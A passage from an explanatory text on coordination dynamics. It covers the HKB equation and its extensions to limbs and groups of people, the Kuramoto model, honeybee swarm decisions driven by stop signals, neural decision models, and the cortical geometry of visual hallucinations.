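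The first effect is well supported, since people stayed in a pattern they would otherwise have left. The second depends on the model. The fluctuations could also have grown because the valley was shallow, but the researchers reject this because the fingers would then have slipped into the in-phase pattern. However, their term for intention has the same shape as the term with a and the opposite sign, so holding on amounts to lowering a. If b had also become very small at those rates, anti-phase could be the only valley left and still be shallow, and the fluctuations could have grown with Q unchanged. One could test this by pushing the fingers while people hold on and timing the recovery, which would be fast in a deep valley with strong disturbances and slow in a shallow valley.

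Everyone in the study first let the movement pattern change, and afterwards tried to maintain it. In preliminary tests, people who had begun by trying to maintain the pattern found it extremely difficult to stop resisting later, and none of them switched cleanly. So telling people not to intervene does not reliably return them to a neutral state. The three participants who never switched may have been resisting without meaning to, so the researchers left them out of the comparison of fluctuations before and after the switch.

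All this limits the claim that nothing directs the switch. The metronome sets only a rate, and the instructions don't specify the new pattern or when to change, so the in-phase pattern forms without anyone specifying it, just as rolls form in a heated pan of oil. But a person, unlike the oil, can resist the change. Kelso writes that after the switch people could not return to anti-phase movement at the same rate even if they meant to, but Dechaux and colleagues cite experiments in which people did. The original HKB equation applies to people who let the pattern change on its own. For anyone else, it needs an additional term for what the person is trying to do.

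## One coupling law for rhythms shared between people

In 1990, Richard Schmidt, Claudia Carello and Michael Turvey reported an experiment on coordination between limbs that, unlike one person's two fingers, did not share a body or a brain. Two people sat near each other, each swinging one lower leg and watching the other's, while a metronome sped up. As the rate rose, anti-phase swinging gave way to in-phase swinging, but in-phase did not turn into anti-phase. Fluctuations in relative phase grew before the switch.

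The HKB equation describes this with different values of a and b. Fuchs and Kelso, in *Movement Coordination*, call the theory universal because it also covers an arm and a leg, two joints of one limb, and two people who watch each other. On this view, relative phase obeys the same equation in each case, although the coupling (the influence of each rhythm on the other) may differ in strength and in how it is transmitted.

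Kelso (2022), in *On the coordination dynamics of (animate) moving bodies*, lists the findings that carry over from one person to two. Pairs have the same two stable patterns, switch at a critical rate, and fluctuate more before switching. Critical slowing down is the exception, so increased fluctuations are the only evidence that the anti-phase pattern between people weakens before the switch.

### Limbs with different natural rates

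The original equation assumes that the two sides are alike. An arm and a leg are not, and neither are two people. Each limb has a natural frequency, the rate at which it would move if nothing else influenced it. Fuchs and Kelso show that a small difference in natural frequency adds a constant to the equation:

dφ/dt = Δω − a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ is how far the first limb is ahead of the second, and Δω is the first limb's natural frequency minus the second's, in radians per second.

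Exchanging the limbs leaves the original equation unchanged but reverses the sign of a fixed Δω. Δω therefore breaks the symmetry explicitly, as an external field does in a magnet. It adds a term −Δω·φ to the landscape for φ, which tilts the landscape towards the side where the naturally faster limb leads.

Tilting a valley moves its lowest point. Close to in-phase, the equation is roughly dφ/dt = Δω − (4b + a)φ, so φ settles at Δω/(4b + a). Close to anti-phase, it settles Δω/(4b − a) beyond π. With a = 1, b = 1 and Δω = 0.3, the shift is 0.3/5 = 0.06 radians (about 3°) in-phase and 0.3/3 = 0.1 radians (about 6°) in anti-phase. The faster limb leads by more in anti-phase because that valley is shallower.

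The gap widens as movement speeds up. At b = 0.5 the full equation gives shifts of 0.10 and 0.35 radians. The anti-phase valley disappears when b falls to about 0.46, whereas with identical limbs it lasts until 0.25. A large enough difference also removes the in-phase valley, which could never happen in the original equation. At a = b = 1 this takes a Δω of about 2.7, or 0.44 cycles per second. Above that value φ keeps increasing, but it slows each time it passes where the valley used to be. The limbs repeatedly fall into step for a while and then drift apart, which Kelso calls metastability.

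In *Phase Transitions and Critical Fluctuations in Rhythmic Coordination*, four people moved a wrist and an ankle in time with a metronome. As the metronome sped up, anti-phase movement changed either to in-phase movement or to a wandering phase. In-phase movement occasionally began to wander too, a change the original equation cannot produce.

The extra term also predicts which route a switch takes. From anti-phase, φ can reach in-phase either by falling to 0 or by rising to 2π, which are the same pattern. Identical limbs should take each route equally often. If the limbs differ, the faster one should usually gain until it is a full cycle ahead. Fuchs and Kelso report that experiments agree with these predictions.

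Psychologists can set Δω by having people swing pendulums of different lengths from the wrist, because a long pendulum swings more slowly than a short one. Schmidt, Bienvenu and colleagues, in *A comparison of intra- and interpersonal interlimb coordination*, compared one person swinging two pendulums with two people swinging one each. They varied the pattern, the rate and the difference in natural frequency. Both arrangements behaved as the extended equation predicts, but the coupling was weaker between people than within one person. In that equation, halving both a and b doubles the small shifts in phase and halves the largest difference in frequency at which coordination is possible. Two people should therefore lose their coordination at a smaller difference in frequency than one person would.

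### Coordination that nobody intended

People in the leg and pendulum experiments were trying to coordinate. The equation is meant to describe tendencies that exist even when people aren't trying to, so a fairer test gives them no reason to coordinate. Researchers had also questioned how relevant wrist pendulums are to ordinary life, and Goodman, Isenhower and colleagues describe rocking chairs as a more commonplace replacement.

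van Eck (2018), in *Rethinking the explanatory power of dynamical models in cognitive science*, gives an account of a rocking-chair study that Michael Richardson and colleagues published in 2007. Two people sat side by side and each rocked at a comfortable pace for 90 seconds. The experimenters said that they were testing the ergonomics of the chairs and had people rock in pairs to save time. Each person looked at a red dot on the armrest of the other chair, straight ahead or off to the side, which put the partner in full view, in the corner of the eye or out of sight. In some trials one chair had an extra 27 kg in its base, which changed its natural rocking rate.

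| View of the partner | Chairs of equal mass | Chairs differing by 27 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Coordination | Weaker coordination |
| From the corner of the eye | Coordination | None |
| None | None | None |

In the extended equation, the extra mass sets Δω and the direction of gaze sets the strength of the coupling. Coordination should fail first where the coupling is weak and Δω is large, and it did. But an equation with sin φ alone would also predict the pattern in the table. The evidence for the sin 2φ term is that the relative phase of the rocking clustered near anti-phase as well as near in-phase.

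### From two people to eight

In the 1970s the Japanese physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto devised a model of many oscillators, originally to explain rhythms in chemical reactions. An oscillator here is anything that repeats a cycle, and θᵢ is how far the i-th of N oscillators has got through its cycle:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ − (K/N) Σⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Each oscillator has its own natural frequency ωᵢ. The sum over all the other oscillators slows it down if it is ahead of them and speeds it up if it is behind. K is the coupling strength.

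To see what the whole population does, imagine the oscillators as runners on a circular track of radius 1. The order parameter r is the distance from the centre of the track to the runners' average position. It is 0 if they are evenly spread and 1 if they are all in the same place. With Ψ as the direction of that average position, the equation becomes

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ − K·r·sin(θᵢ − Ψ)

An oscillator now responds only to the crowd, and it can keep pace if its natural frequency is within K·r of the crowd's. As more oscillators join, r grows, which lets still more join.

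For an infinitely large population there is a sharp threshold. If the natural frequencies follow a Lorentz distribution, a bell curve with long tails, and γ is its half-width, synchrony begins at K = 2γ. Above that value

r = √(1 − 2γ/K)

With γ = 0.5, r stays at 0 until K reaches 1, then rises to 0.5 at K = 1.33. This is a continuous phase transition, like the onset of magnetisation.

For two oscillators, the model reduces to dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ, which is the extended finger equation with b = 0. It has an in-phase valley but no anti-phase one. Theories of crowds and theories of pairs therefore differed on whether anti-phase coordination should exist, and hardly anyone had studied groups of intermediate size.

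Zhang, Kelso and Tognoli (2018), in *Critical diversity*, tested 15 groups of eight people. Each person tapped on a touchpad and saw everyone's taps as flashes on a ring of lights. Each trial began with 10 seconds in which metronomes set one tapping rate for half of the group and one for the other half. The two rates were equal in some trials, at 1.5 taps per second, and different in others, at 1.35 and 1.65 or 1.2 and 1.8. After a short gap, people tapped for 50 seconds without metronomes while watching the lights. They were told to keep to their own rate and were given no instruction to coordinate.

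People nevertheless fell into step, usually briefly, with episodes of steady relative phase lasting 4.6 seconds on average. At the two smaller differences in rate, trials with more coordination within the groups of four also had more coordination between them, so the eight people were merging into one group. At the largest difference, trials with more coordination within the groups had less between them. The researchers estimated that this reversal occurred at a difference of about 0.5 taps per second. Members of a group also coordinated less well with each other when the other group had a different rate.

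To model these results, Zhang, Beetle and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting empirical phenomena and theoretical models of biological coordination across scales*, added the second term of the finger equation to Kuramoto's:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ − A Σⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) − B Σⱼ sin 2(θᵢ − θⱼ)

For two people, this is the extended finger equation with a = 2A and b = B. If the oscillators are identical, anti-phase relations are stable whenever 2B > A, however many oscillators there are. For two oscillators, this is the familiar condition b/a > 1/4. When this condition holds, a group of N people has 2^(N−1) stable patterns, or 128 for eight people, whereas without the second term it has only one.

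The researchers assumed that A and B were equal and set both to 0.105 to match the middle condition. When they then simulated all three conditions, the slope relating coordination between groups to coordination within them was 0.97 for equal rates, 0.32 for the middle condition and −0.11 for the largest difference, which reproduces the human pattern of merging and separation.

Kuramoto's model does almost as well here. With B = 0 and A = 0.154 the slopes are 0.97, 0.29 and −0.01, and the only failure is that the last slope is not clearly negative. The evidence for the second term comes from the relative phases of pairs. The researchers pooled these across all pairs and found a large peak at in-phase and a smaller one at anti-phase, most clearly when everyone had the same rate. Simulations with both terms reproduced the two peaks, while simulations with Kuramoto's term alone had a trough at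 anti-phase in every condition.

The size of the second term is less certain. The researchers set A equal to B, which already makes 2B greater than A, so they assumed a ratio at which anti-phase is stable and did not estimate it. Anti-phase relations can also arise without a second term. In a model by Hyunsuk Hong and Steven Strogatz, some oscillators are attracted to the rest and others are repelled. Zhang and colleagues object that this model does not make in-phase and anti-phase patterns both stable for the same pair, and so cannot explain switches between them.

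Their own recordings contain such a switch. Two people tapped in-phase for about 25 seconds while a third, tapping at a different rate, repeatedly fell into step with one of them and then drifted away. Each encounter disturbed the pair a little more, and after the third the pair switched to anti-phase. If both members of an in-phase pair respond equally to a third person, that person speeds them up or slows them down together and leaves their relative phase unchanged. So to reproduce the disturbances, the researchers had to make one person's A nearly ten times as large as everyone else's.

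The equation cannot explain one finding from the tapping experiment. With rates of 1.2 and 1.8, people in different groups tapped in a ratio near 2:3 more often than expected by chance. The model contains only differences between phases, so adding the same amount to everyone's natural frequency would change the ratio of their rates but not their coordination. No ratio except 1:1 can therefore be special in this model.

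In the model, merging gives way to separation at a difference of 0.4 taps per second, not 0.5, and Zhang and colleagues suggest testing this with finer steps between 0.3 and 0.6. In later theoretical work, Joseph McKinley and colleagues showed in 2021 that coupling to a third oscillator can stabilise anti-phase in a pair that could not sustain it alone. *Collective decision making by embodied neural agents* (2024) uses oscillators of this kind as simple nervous systems for simulated agents that must choose between two sources of a stimulus. This applies the model but does not test whether it describes people's behaviour.

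### Does the same equation mean the same law?

Kelso, in *Unifying Large- and Small-Scale Theories of Coordination*, describes the extended equation as a law of coordination that does not depend on any particular material. There is a deflating explanation for its wide reach. The two conditions behind the equation, that it repeats every cycle and treats left and right alike, have nothing to do with fingers in particular. They hold for any two rhythms that are alike and influence each other weakly, and any smooth law that meets them is a sum of sines:

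dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ − 3c sin 3φ − …

The first two terms are the shortest form that gives two stable patterns, one steadier than the other, since the second term alone would make them equally stable. Once experimenters have found a strong in-phase pattern and a weaker anti-phase one in two different systems, the same short equation will fit both reasonably well, partly because of the mathematical properties of sines.

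But the mathematics does not guarantee that there are two stable patterns. Two people linked only by sight could have had just one, as Kuramoto's oscillators do. Speeding up could have left anti-phase swinging stable, or the switch could have come without any rise in fluctuations. Any of these results would have counted against the general idea of a valley that becomes shallower and disappears, but many other equations contain such a valley. Even the larger phase shift in anti-phase would follow from any law in which the anti-phase valley is the shallower one.

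A stricter test would use the two-term form. Recovery rates in the two patterns equal 4b + a and 4b − a, so measuring them fixes both constants. The equation then predicts, without further fitting, how different the natural frequencies must be before in-phase coordination breaks down. A sizeable third term would change that value. Testing this between people requires the recovery times that are missing from Kelso's list.

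Magnets and fluids share a measured exponent, which is much harder to explain away. Large crowds might provide comparable evidence. Zhang and colleagues point out that in Kuramoto's model, just above the threshold for synchrony, r grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold, but with the second term it grows in direct proportion to that distance. A group of eight people is far too small to show the difference.

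Fingers, legs and rocking chairs may instead behave alike because a person is perceiving the movement in every case. Wilson and Bingham (2008) argue that people detect relative phase from relative direction, meaning whether two things are moving the same way. In-phase movements always go the same way and anti-phase movements always go opposite ways, while other relations mix the two. People can see relative direction or feel it in their own limbs. If this is right, the similarity has a specific common cause and doesn't show that the details of the system are irrelevant.

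Wilson, Snapp-Childs and Bingham (2010) tested the perceptual account by training people to recognise a relative phase of 90° on a screen. Afterwards the trainees moved more steadily at 90°, although they had not practised the movement. The perceptual account predicts this improvement directly. The finger equation has no valley at 90°, so its supporters would have to add a term for what the person has learned.

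Kelso offers less evidence on animals. He cites work by Granatosky and colleagues, which found that nine species of mammals and birds changed gait to avoid unstable movement and not to save energy. This supports the idea that instability causes switching, but it does not show that an equation written for two fingers also describes how four legs move.

The link between the two rhythms can also take many forms. People coordinate by sight, sound and touch, and a rider coordinates with a horse largely by feel. *Entrainment and Synchronization in Heterogeneous Networks of Haken-Kelso-Bunz (HKB) Oscillators* (2015) describes experiments in which people coordinate with a virtual player whose movements follow the HKB equations. These differences leave the two-term form unchanged, but they can change a and b, and therefore which patterns remain stable.

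Suppose each person responds to where the other's leg was τ seconds ago, and both swing at the same rate, Ω radians per second. If the coupling is weak, the equation keeps its form, but a becomes a·cos(Ωτ) and b becomes b·cos(2Ωτ). With a delay of a tenth of a second, the ratio b/a falls to 85% of its original value at half a cycle per second and to 38% at one cycle per second. A fixed delay would therefore weaken anti-phase swinging at higher rates, even if nothing else about the two people changed. The real effect may be smaller, because people anticipate a regular movement.

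With stronger coupling, delay can create new coordination patterns as well as rescale the constants. *The effects of delay on the HKB model of human motor coordination* (2022) finds such patterns in the full oscillator model, including one in which the limbs are a quarter of a cycle apart. So two people and one person's hands could switch from anti-phase to in-phase under the same equation for different reasons. Delayed sight could lower b/a between two people, while something inside the body could lower it between one person's hands.

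## How a honeybee swarm decides without a controller

Researchers can watch the bees in a honeybee swarm influence one another by dancing and head-butting. In the finger and leg experiments, they inferred the coupling between two rhythms from how the relative phase behaved.

In spring, several thousand workers leave a crowded hive with the old queen and hang in a cluster nearby, often from a branch, until they find a new home. About 5% of the bees, called scouts, search for one (Rangel and colleagues, 2010). The other bees stay fairly still and serve as the swarm's food store.

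A scout that finds a cavity inspects its volume, entrance and height above the ground. Back at the cluster, she performs a waggle dance that indicates where the site is. The better the site, the more intensely she dances. Other scouts follow her directions and may then dance for the site too. As *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* points out, most scouts visit only one site, so few could compare the candidates. Scouts also lose interest after a while and stop dancing.

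The search ends when enough scouts are present at one site, a number biologists call a quorum. Scouts that notice the crowd fly back to the swarm and make a piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm up for flight. According to *Moving without a purpose*, this can happen while some dancers are still advertising other sites. The procedure works well. When Seeley and Buhrman (2001) offered swarms one excellent nest box and four merely acceptable ones, the swarms were able to pick out the excellent one.

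### Who stops whom

Dances alone could leave a swarm divided between two good sites. In many models of decisions in brains, each group of neurons suppresses its rivals. These models led Seeley, Visscher and colleagues to look for similar suppression among scouts (*Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, 2012). Biologists already knew of a suitable signal, which a forager gives after meeting danger at a food source. She butts bees that are dancing for that source and vibrates briefly, which makes them more likely to stop dancing.

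Close-up recordings of 40 dancing scouts showed that swarms use this stop signal too. Twenty-three of the dancers received a total of 109 signals, and they stopped dancing on average 36 seconds after the signals began. A single signal rarely had an immediate effect. In 109 further dances, the signals were concentrated towards the end, even when the dance was long, and the researchers concluded that the signals caused the dances to end. The timing could also mean that dancers about to give up attract more signals, but the signal's known effect on foragers makes the researchers' explanation more likely.

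To find out who was signalling to whom, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest cavities. They put out two identical boxes and painted visiting scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other. The table shows how many stop signals the dancers received.

| Period | From scouts of the other box | From scouts of the same box |
|---|---|---|
| While the swarm was choosing | 213 | 24 |
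| After piping had begun | 185 | 210 |

While the swarms were choosing, scouts aimed 90% of these signals at dancers for the rival site. Once piping had begun, they divided the signals in proportion to the number of scouts marked in each colour. The signals now stopped dancers for both sites, which helps keep the scouts on the cluster until take-off.

If stop signals serve mainly to suppress rivals, a swarm with only one site should use few of them while choosing. This held in two more swarms that each had a single box. Only 26% of their dancers received a stop signal during the choice, compared with 66% when there were two boxes. After the choice, the figures rose to 86% with one box and 77% with two.

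Because there were only four swarms and one persistent bee can send many signals, Seeley and colleagues also counted the bees that signalled. At least 46 signalled to dancers for rival sites during the choice, and at least 14 signalled to dancers for their own site. The researchers do not know how a scout recognises a rival. She may smell where the dancer has been or read the location from the dance.

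### When a deadlock breaks

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analyse a model based on these observations. Let A and B be the fractions of scouts committed to two sites, and let U = 1 − A − B be the fraction committed to neither. If both sites have the same value v, and one ignores random fluctuations,

dA/dt = vU + vUA − A/v − σAB

dB/dt = vU + vUB − B/v − σAB

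The first term on the right is discovery, in which uncommitted scouts find the site for themselves. The second is recruitment by dancers, and the third is abandonment, which is slower for better sites. The last is cross-inhibition, with strength σ, in which scouts for one site stop scouts for the other from dancing.

In a deadlock A equals B. To see whether the deadlock lasts, suppose that one site has a small lead D = A − B. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

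dD/dt = (vU − 1/v)D

The larger group's lead shrinks if U is below 1/v² and grows if U is above it. Stop signals don't change the lead directly, because encounters between rivals remove the same number of dancers from each group. But they return those dancers to the uncommitted pool, which raises U. When the pool is large enough, the larger group recruits from it faster than its own members give up.

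At the critical point U = 1/v², so A = B = (v² − 1)/(2v²). Putting these values into the first equation and setting dA/dt to zero leaves 1/v = σA². The critical strength of inhibition is therefore

σ* = 4v³/(v² − 1)²

The level of inhibition σ needed to break a deadlock between two equal sites falls as their value v rises, from about 3.6 for v = 2 to 1.7 for v = 3. With σ at 2.5, a swarm would stay deadlocked between two sites of value 2 but would settle on one of two sites of value 3. (One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses this relation.) If v is 1 or less, no amount of inhibition breaks the deadlock.

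A swarm can break the deadlock and still not reach a decision. In the same equations, with v = 3 and σ = 2, the leading site ends up with 62% of the scouts, short of the 70% quorum that Pais and colleagues use in some of their simulations. With σ = 3 it gets 74%. The lead grows smoothly from zero as σ passes σ*, as magnetisation does in cooling iron, whereas the fingers jump from anti-phase to in-phase.

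Stop signals can break a deadlock only if scouts aim them at dancers for rival sites. If scouts stopped dancers for their own site just as readily, the bigger group would lose more dancers than the smaller one. A third site has the same levelling effect, since its scouts stop more dancers from the bigger of the other two groups. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, found that with these rates a swarm could never choose among three or more equally good sites. It could choose once they made dances and stop signals stronger relative to individual discovery and abandonment. In their version, the signalling needed to rule out a deadlock grows with the square of the number of sites. With somewhat less signalling, both deadlock and decision are stable, and chance can determine which occurs.

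The exact values of σ* depend on convenient assumptions. Pais and colleagues set the rates of discovery and recruitment equal to v and the rate of abandonment to 1/v, but nobody has measured v for a tree hole. They also treat σ as fixed, although a 2021 experimental paper is titled *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*.

The model's most interesting prediction is that a swarm will choose neither site when both are poor. In a simulation with σ = 1, the swarm stays deadlocked between two poor sites until a third site, with a value of 4, appears and wins. Pais and colleagues think this waiting explains how swarms find the excellent box among four acceptable ones. But they also describe an earlier model without deadlock, in which recruitment to mediocre sites is so slow that a better site can overtake them. Counting scouts at two equally mediocre boxes would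 help decide between the two explanations. In a deadlock, the number of scouts should level off below the quorum, whereas with slow recruitment it should eventually reach the quorum.

### What it means to have no controller

When the sites are equal and σ is above σ*, the winner depends on chance, such as which box a scout finds first. A small lead then grows, and the symmetry breaks spontaneously, as in a magnet. A waggle dance indicates a particular site, but dancers for the other site recruit in the same way. The stop signal contains no information about sites, and both sides use the same one.

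A difference in quality between the sites breaks the symmetry explicitly. If the difference is large enough, the only attractor is the one for the better site. If it is small and inhibition is strong, the worse site also has an attractor and sometimes wins, so avoiding deadlock may make the swarm more prone to mistakes. When the sites are unequal, their quality largely determines which one wins, while the scouts reach agreement through self-organisation.

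The queen does not choose the site, but some bees have more influence than others. Scouts are a small minority of the swarm, and Rangel and colleagues say that the bees that signal the start of a swarm's exodus from the hive control when it leaves. *Revising the Superorganism* uses honeybees to challenge the view that a colony's order simply arises from local interactions, and argues that the colony is organised hierarchically. Piping could support this argument, since a few scouts start it and it changes what thousands of bees do. But those scouts pipe in response to a crowd that none of them assembled, and they determine when the choice ends rather than which site is chosen.

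Control can be decentralised even if individuals can compare sites. A scout that had compared two sites would still have to recruit others and could not impose her preference on the swarm. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals of the ant Temnothorax rugatulus* adds to the evidence that individual ants can still compare sites, an ability biologists have suggested they lost because their colonies do the comparing.

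Natural selection complicates the comparison with heated oil because it has shaped when scouts dance and whom they stop. In the model, selection could tune σ so that swarms accept either of two equal sites only if both are good enough. Pais and colleagues also suggest that scouts might signal more as time passes, so that a swarm running out of honey would settle for a poor site. Selection can therefore favour rules that generally lead to good homes, though it cannot determine which tree a particular swarm will choose.

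A process without a controller still has a mechanism. The parts are scouts, their activities are dancing and butting, and the organisation that matters is who signals to whom. Each term in the equations stands for behaviour that an observer can count, so the model meets Kaplan and Craver's requirement much better than the finger equation does. The model also has an order parameter, D, and a control parameter, σ, so it provides both kinds of explanation.

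The swarm model also has a derivation that the finger model lacks. Pais and colleagues prove that when the sites are good and nearly equal, the uncommitted fraction U settles quickly while D changes slowly. One slow variable is then enough to describe the decision, much as in Haken's treatment of the laser. The proof is about the model, which assumes that any scout is equally likely to meet any other. In *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (2017), Gray, Franci and colleagues point out that the model therefore cannot show how the decision depends on which scouts meet.

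### Scouts and neurons

In 2001 Marius Usher and James McClelland proposed a model of how brains make simple perceptual choices, such as whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. Two groups of neurons with activities x₁ and x₂ receive evidence I₁ and I₂ for the two answers. Their activity leaks away at a rate k, and they inhibit each other with strength w. In a simplified form without noise,

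dx₁/dt = I₁ − kx₁ − wx₂

dx₂/dt = I₂ − kx₂ − wx₁

The difference x = x₁ − x₂ then obeys

dx/dt = (I₁ − I₂) + (w − k)x

The first group to reach a threshold determines the answer, as a quorum does for the bees. Rafal Bogacz and colleagues showed in 2006 that if w equals k and both are large, the model comes close to the best possible procedure, which takes the least time on average for a given error rate. In *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* (2009), Marshall, Dornhaus and colleagues applied the same analysis to insect colonies and argued that they may also be able to decide optimally, in a very similar way.

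Later work weakened the claim that colonies decide optimally. In the model that supported this claim, scouts convert rivals directly to their own site, but Seeley and colleagues found that real scouts only stop their rivals. They also showed that direct conversion leads to a permanent deadlock between equal sites if scouts abandon sites at even a tiny rate. Pais and colleagues report that their own model is not statistically optimal for the values they studied. They also question the standard, because an animal benefits from the value of what it chooses and not from being right, so a swarm that picks the second-best of two excellent cavities loses very little.

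The two sets of equations also differ in how inhibition works. In the linear neural model, w acts directly on the difference between the two groups. Among the bees, σ cancels out of the difference and acts through the pool of uncommitted scouts, which has no counterpart in the neural model. When the evidence is equal, one neural group still develops a runaway lead if w exceeds k, however strong the evidence is. For the bees, the threshold depends on the value of the sites. *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* likewise notes that the standard model of such choices adds up differences in value and ignores how high the values are. Pais and colleagues point out, though, that some nonlinear neural models behave more like the swarm.

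Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, also object that graded responses like a scout's cannot explain how brains choose well. A scout dances more for a better site, but a neuron either fires or does not. They propose that units with different thresholds can choose well together because more of them will respond to the better option, and report that colonies of the ant *Myrmica kotokui* choose in this way. Their proposal narrows the gap between scouts and neurons, since the neural models describe the activity of whole groups of neurons, which can be graded even if each neuron's response is not.

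### Does a swarm obey the laws of perception?

In *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018) asked whether the swarm model obeys three laws that psychologists established for individuals. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference a person can detect between two stimuli is a fixed fraction of their average strength. Piéron's law holds that people react faster to stronger stimuli, with reaction time falling as a power of the strength. The Hick-Hyman law holds that reaction time rises in proportion to the information a person must process, which increases with the number of options.

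The researchers simulated swarms of typically 500 scouts and found all three patterns, with site quality in place of stimulus strength. The fit to the Hick-Hyman law is loose, because in the law's classic form reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of options, but in most of the simulations it grew exponentially. More signalling made decisions faster but made swarms less able to detect small differences in quality.

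The other two patterns, Piéron's law and Weber's law, follow almost directly from the model's assumptions. In this version the rates of discovery, recruitment and stop-signalling are all proportional to the quality of a site, and abandonment hardly matters when sites are good. Doubling the quality of every site therefore makes everything happen twice as fast and changes nothing else. Decision time is halved, which fits Piéron's law, and the chance of error depends only on the ratio between the qualities, which is Weber's law. Reina and colleagues cite proofs that simple accumulators of this kind always fit Piéron's law. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about whether swarms perceive as people do, but experiments on real swarms would test the assumption that the rates are proportional to quality. That assumption is questionable for stop signals, since Pais and colleagues gave them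 a rate that does not depend on quality.

Reina and colleagues say their results are predictions that still need testing on real colonies. They knew of only one study that had looked for Weber's law in a whole colony. It examined house-hunting rock ants and did not find the law. They reply that rock-ant colonies often split between similar sites and reunite later, so natural selection may have put less pressure on them to decide accurately the first time. They report no test of the other two laws in any insect colony.

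### What the shared equations show

Similar equations can describe a swarm and a brain even if the two work differently. As with coordinated limbs, symmetry explains part of the likeness. When indecision between two equal options gradually loses its stability, the result is almost always a pitchfork bifurcation, in which one attractor gives way to two, whatever the system consists of. Gray and colleagues used this fact to design a network of artificial agents. Each agent adjusts its opinion towards those of its neighbours, without stop signals or a pool of uncommitted members to recruit from. With suitable settings, the network reproduces the swarm's sensitivity to value, so we cannot infer the mechanism from that sensitivity.

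Models of competing accumulators are also used well beyond the cases that inspired them. *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a kilobot swarm* (2023) applies the bees' method to small robots. *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* uses accumulators to model the choices of a single bee, so such models can describe both a swarm and the brain of one of its members. In that study, the simplest version, with separate accumulators for accepting and rejecting a stimulus, did no better than chance, which gives some reassurance that these models do not fit everything.

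The count of 213 signals to rivals against 24 is better evidence for a real likeness. The neural models gave reason to think such inhibition might exist in swarms, but the mathematics of symmetry did not require it. *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies* (Gal and Kronauer, 2022) describes another possible parallel. Ant colonies leave a nest that becomes too warm, and larger colonies tolerate higher temperatures. A model in which ants excite their neighbours and inhibit the whole colony reproduces this, and the researchers compare it to neural circuits. But they inferred the inhibition from a model, whereas Seeley and colleagues could identify which bee had butted which.

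If the difference in value between two options slowly rises and then falls, a decision-maker of the swarm's type should switch at different points on the way up and on the way down. Pais and colleagues suggest testing for this hysteresis in neural circuits, because tree holes don't change in value so smoothly. Finding it would show only that two attractors compete for some range of values. It would not show that the circuit uses stop signals, since the moving fingers show hysteresis without them.

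## Symmetry breaking in the visual cortex

A swarm choosing between two equally good sites can break the symmetry in only two ways, but a sheet of equally active neurons can break its symmetry in many more. Activity can rise in some places and fall in others, forming stripes, squares or honeycombs. Many people have probably hallucinated such patterns.

In the 1920s the psychologist Heinrich Klüver studied the effects of mescaline, the drug in the peyote cactus. He found that the simple geometric images people see early on fall into four classes, which he called form constants: gratings, lattices, honeycombs and chequerboards; cobwebs; tunnels and funnels; and spirals. *Geometric visual hallucinations, Euclidean symmetry and the functional architecture of striate cortex* (Bressloff, Cowan and colleagues, 2001) reports that people also see these forms in flickering light, after taking LSD or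 cannabis, under certain anaesthetics, while falling asleep and when they press hard on both eyeballs. Since such different causes produce the same few forms, the forms probably depend more on how the visual system is built than on what disturbs it.

The hallucinated forms arise in the brain, not the eyes. *A Mathematical Theory of Visual Hallucination Patterns* (Ermentrout and Cowan, 1979) cites a study in which LSD caused visual hallucinations in 13 of 16 blind people, all of whom also had occasional visual experiences without the drug. Some participants had had their eyes removed. Both papers trace the forms to the primary visual cortex, or V1, the sheet of tissue at the back of the brain where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex.

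### Why a tunnel is a set of stripes

Neighbouring points in V1 receive signals from neighbouring points in the visual field, but the map between the two is distorted. The density of the cells that carry signals out of the eye is highest near the centre of gaze and falls roughly as 1/r², where r is the distance from the centre. Each cell has about the same area of V1.

This is enough to work out the map. Let θ be the direction from the centre of gaze. A small patch of the visual field that extends by dr outwards and dθ around has area r·dr·dθ, so the number of cells serving it is proportional to dr·dθ/r, which equals d(ln r)·dθ. The patch therefore takes up an area of cortex equal to the change in ln r times the change in θ. In suitable units, and except very close to the centre, a point in the visual field lands in the cortex at

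x = ln r and y = θ

A ring around the centre of gaze has a constant radius r, so it becomes a vertical line in the cortex. A ray has a constant angle θ and becomes a horizontal line. A spiral on which θ grows in proportion to ln r becomes a slanting line. Tunnel-like rings, funnel-like rays and spirals are therefore all parallel stripes in V1 that differ only in direction. Honeycombs and chequerboards roughly keep their shape, but their cells look larger further from the centre.

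People usually report 30 to 40 repeats of a pattern around a full circle. Bressloff and colleagues take the corresponding strip of cortex, counting both halves of the brain, to be 96 mm long, so each repeat occupies 2.4 to 3.2 mm. With 36 repeats, neighbouring stripes are 2π/36 = 0.175 apart in θ. If stripes in the other direction have the same spacing, each ring of a tunnel should be e^0.175 = 1.19 times as wide as the one inside it. Evenly spaced stripes in V1 would not easily explain evenly spaced rings. This widening supports the view that the pattern forms in the cortex, but any mechanism that produced an evenly spaced cortical pattern would have the same effect.

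### How the uniform state becomes unstable

Ermentrout and Cowan set out to explain why stripes form at all. They modelled V1 as a flat sheet of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, in which the strength of each connection depends only on the kinds of neuron and the distance between them. Uniform low activity is always a possible state of such a sheet, and the question is whether small departures from it grow.

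Bressloff and colleagues give a simpler version with a single population, in which short-range connections excite and longer ones inhibit. For small departures a from the uniform state, and with time measured in units of how fast activity fades, it reads

∂a/∂t = −a + g ∫ w(|r − r′|) a(r′) dr′

Here r and r′ are positions in the sheet, w is the strength of the connection between them, and g measures how excitable the tissue is.

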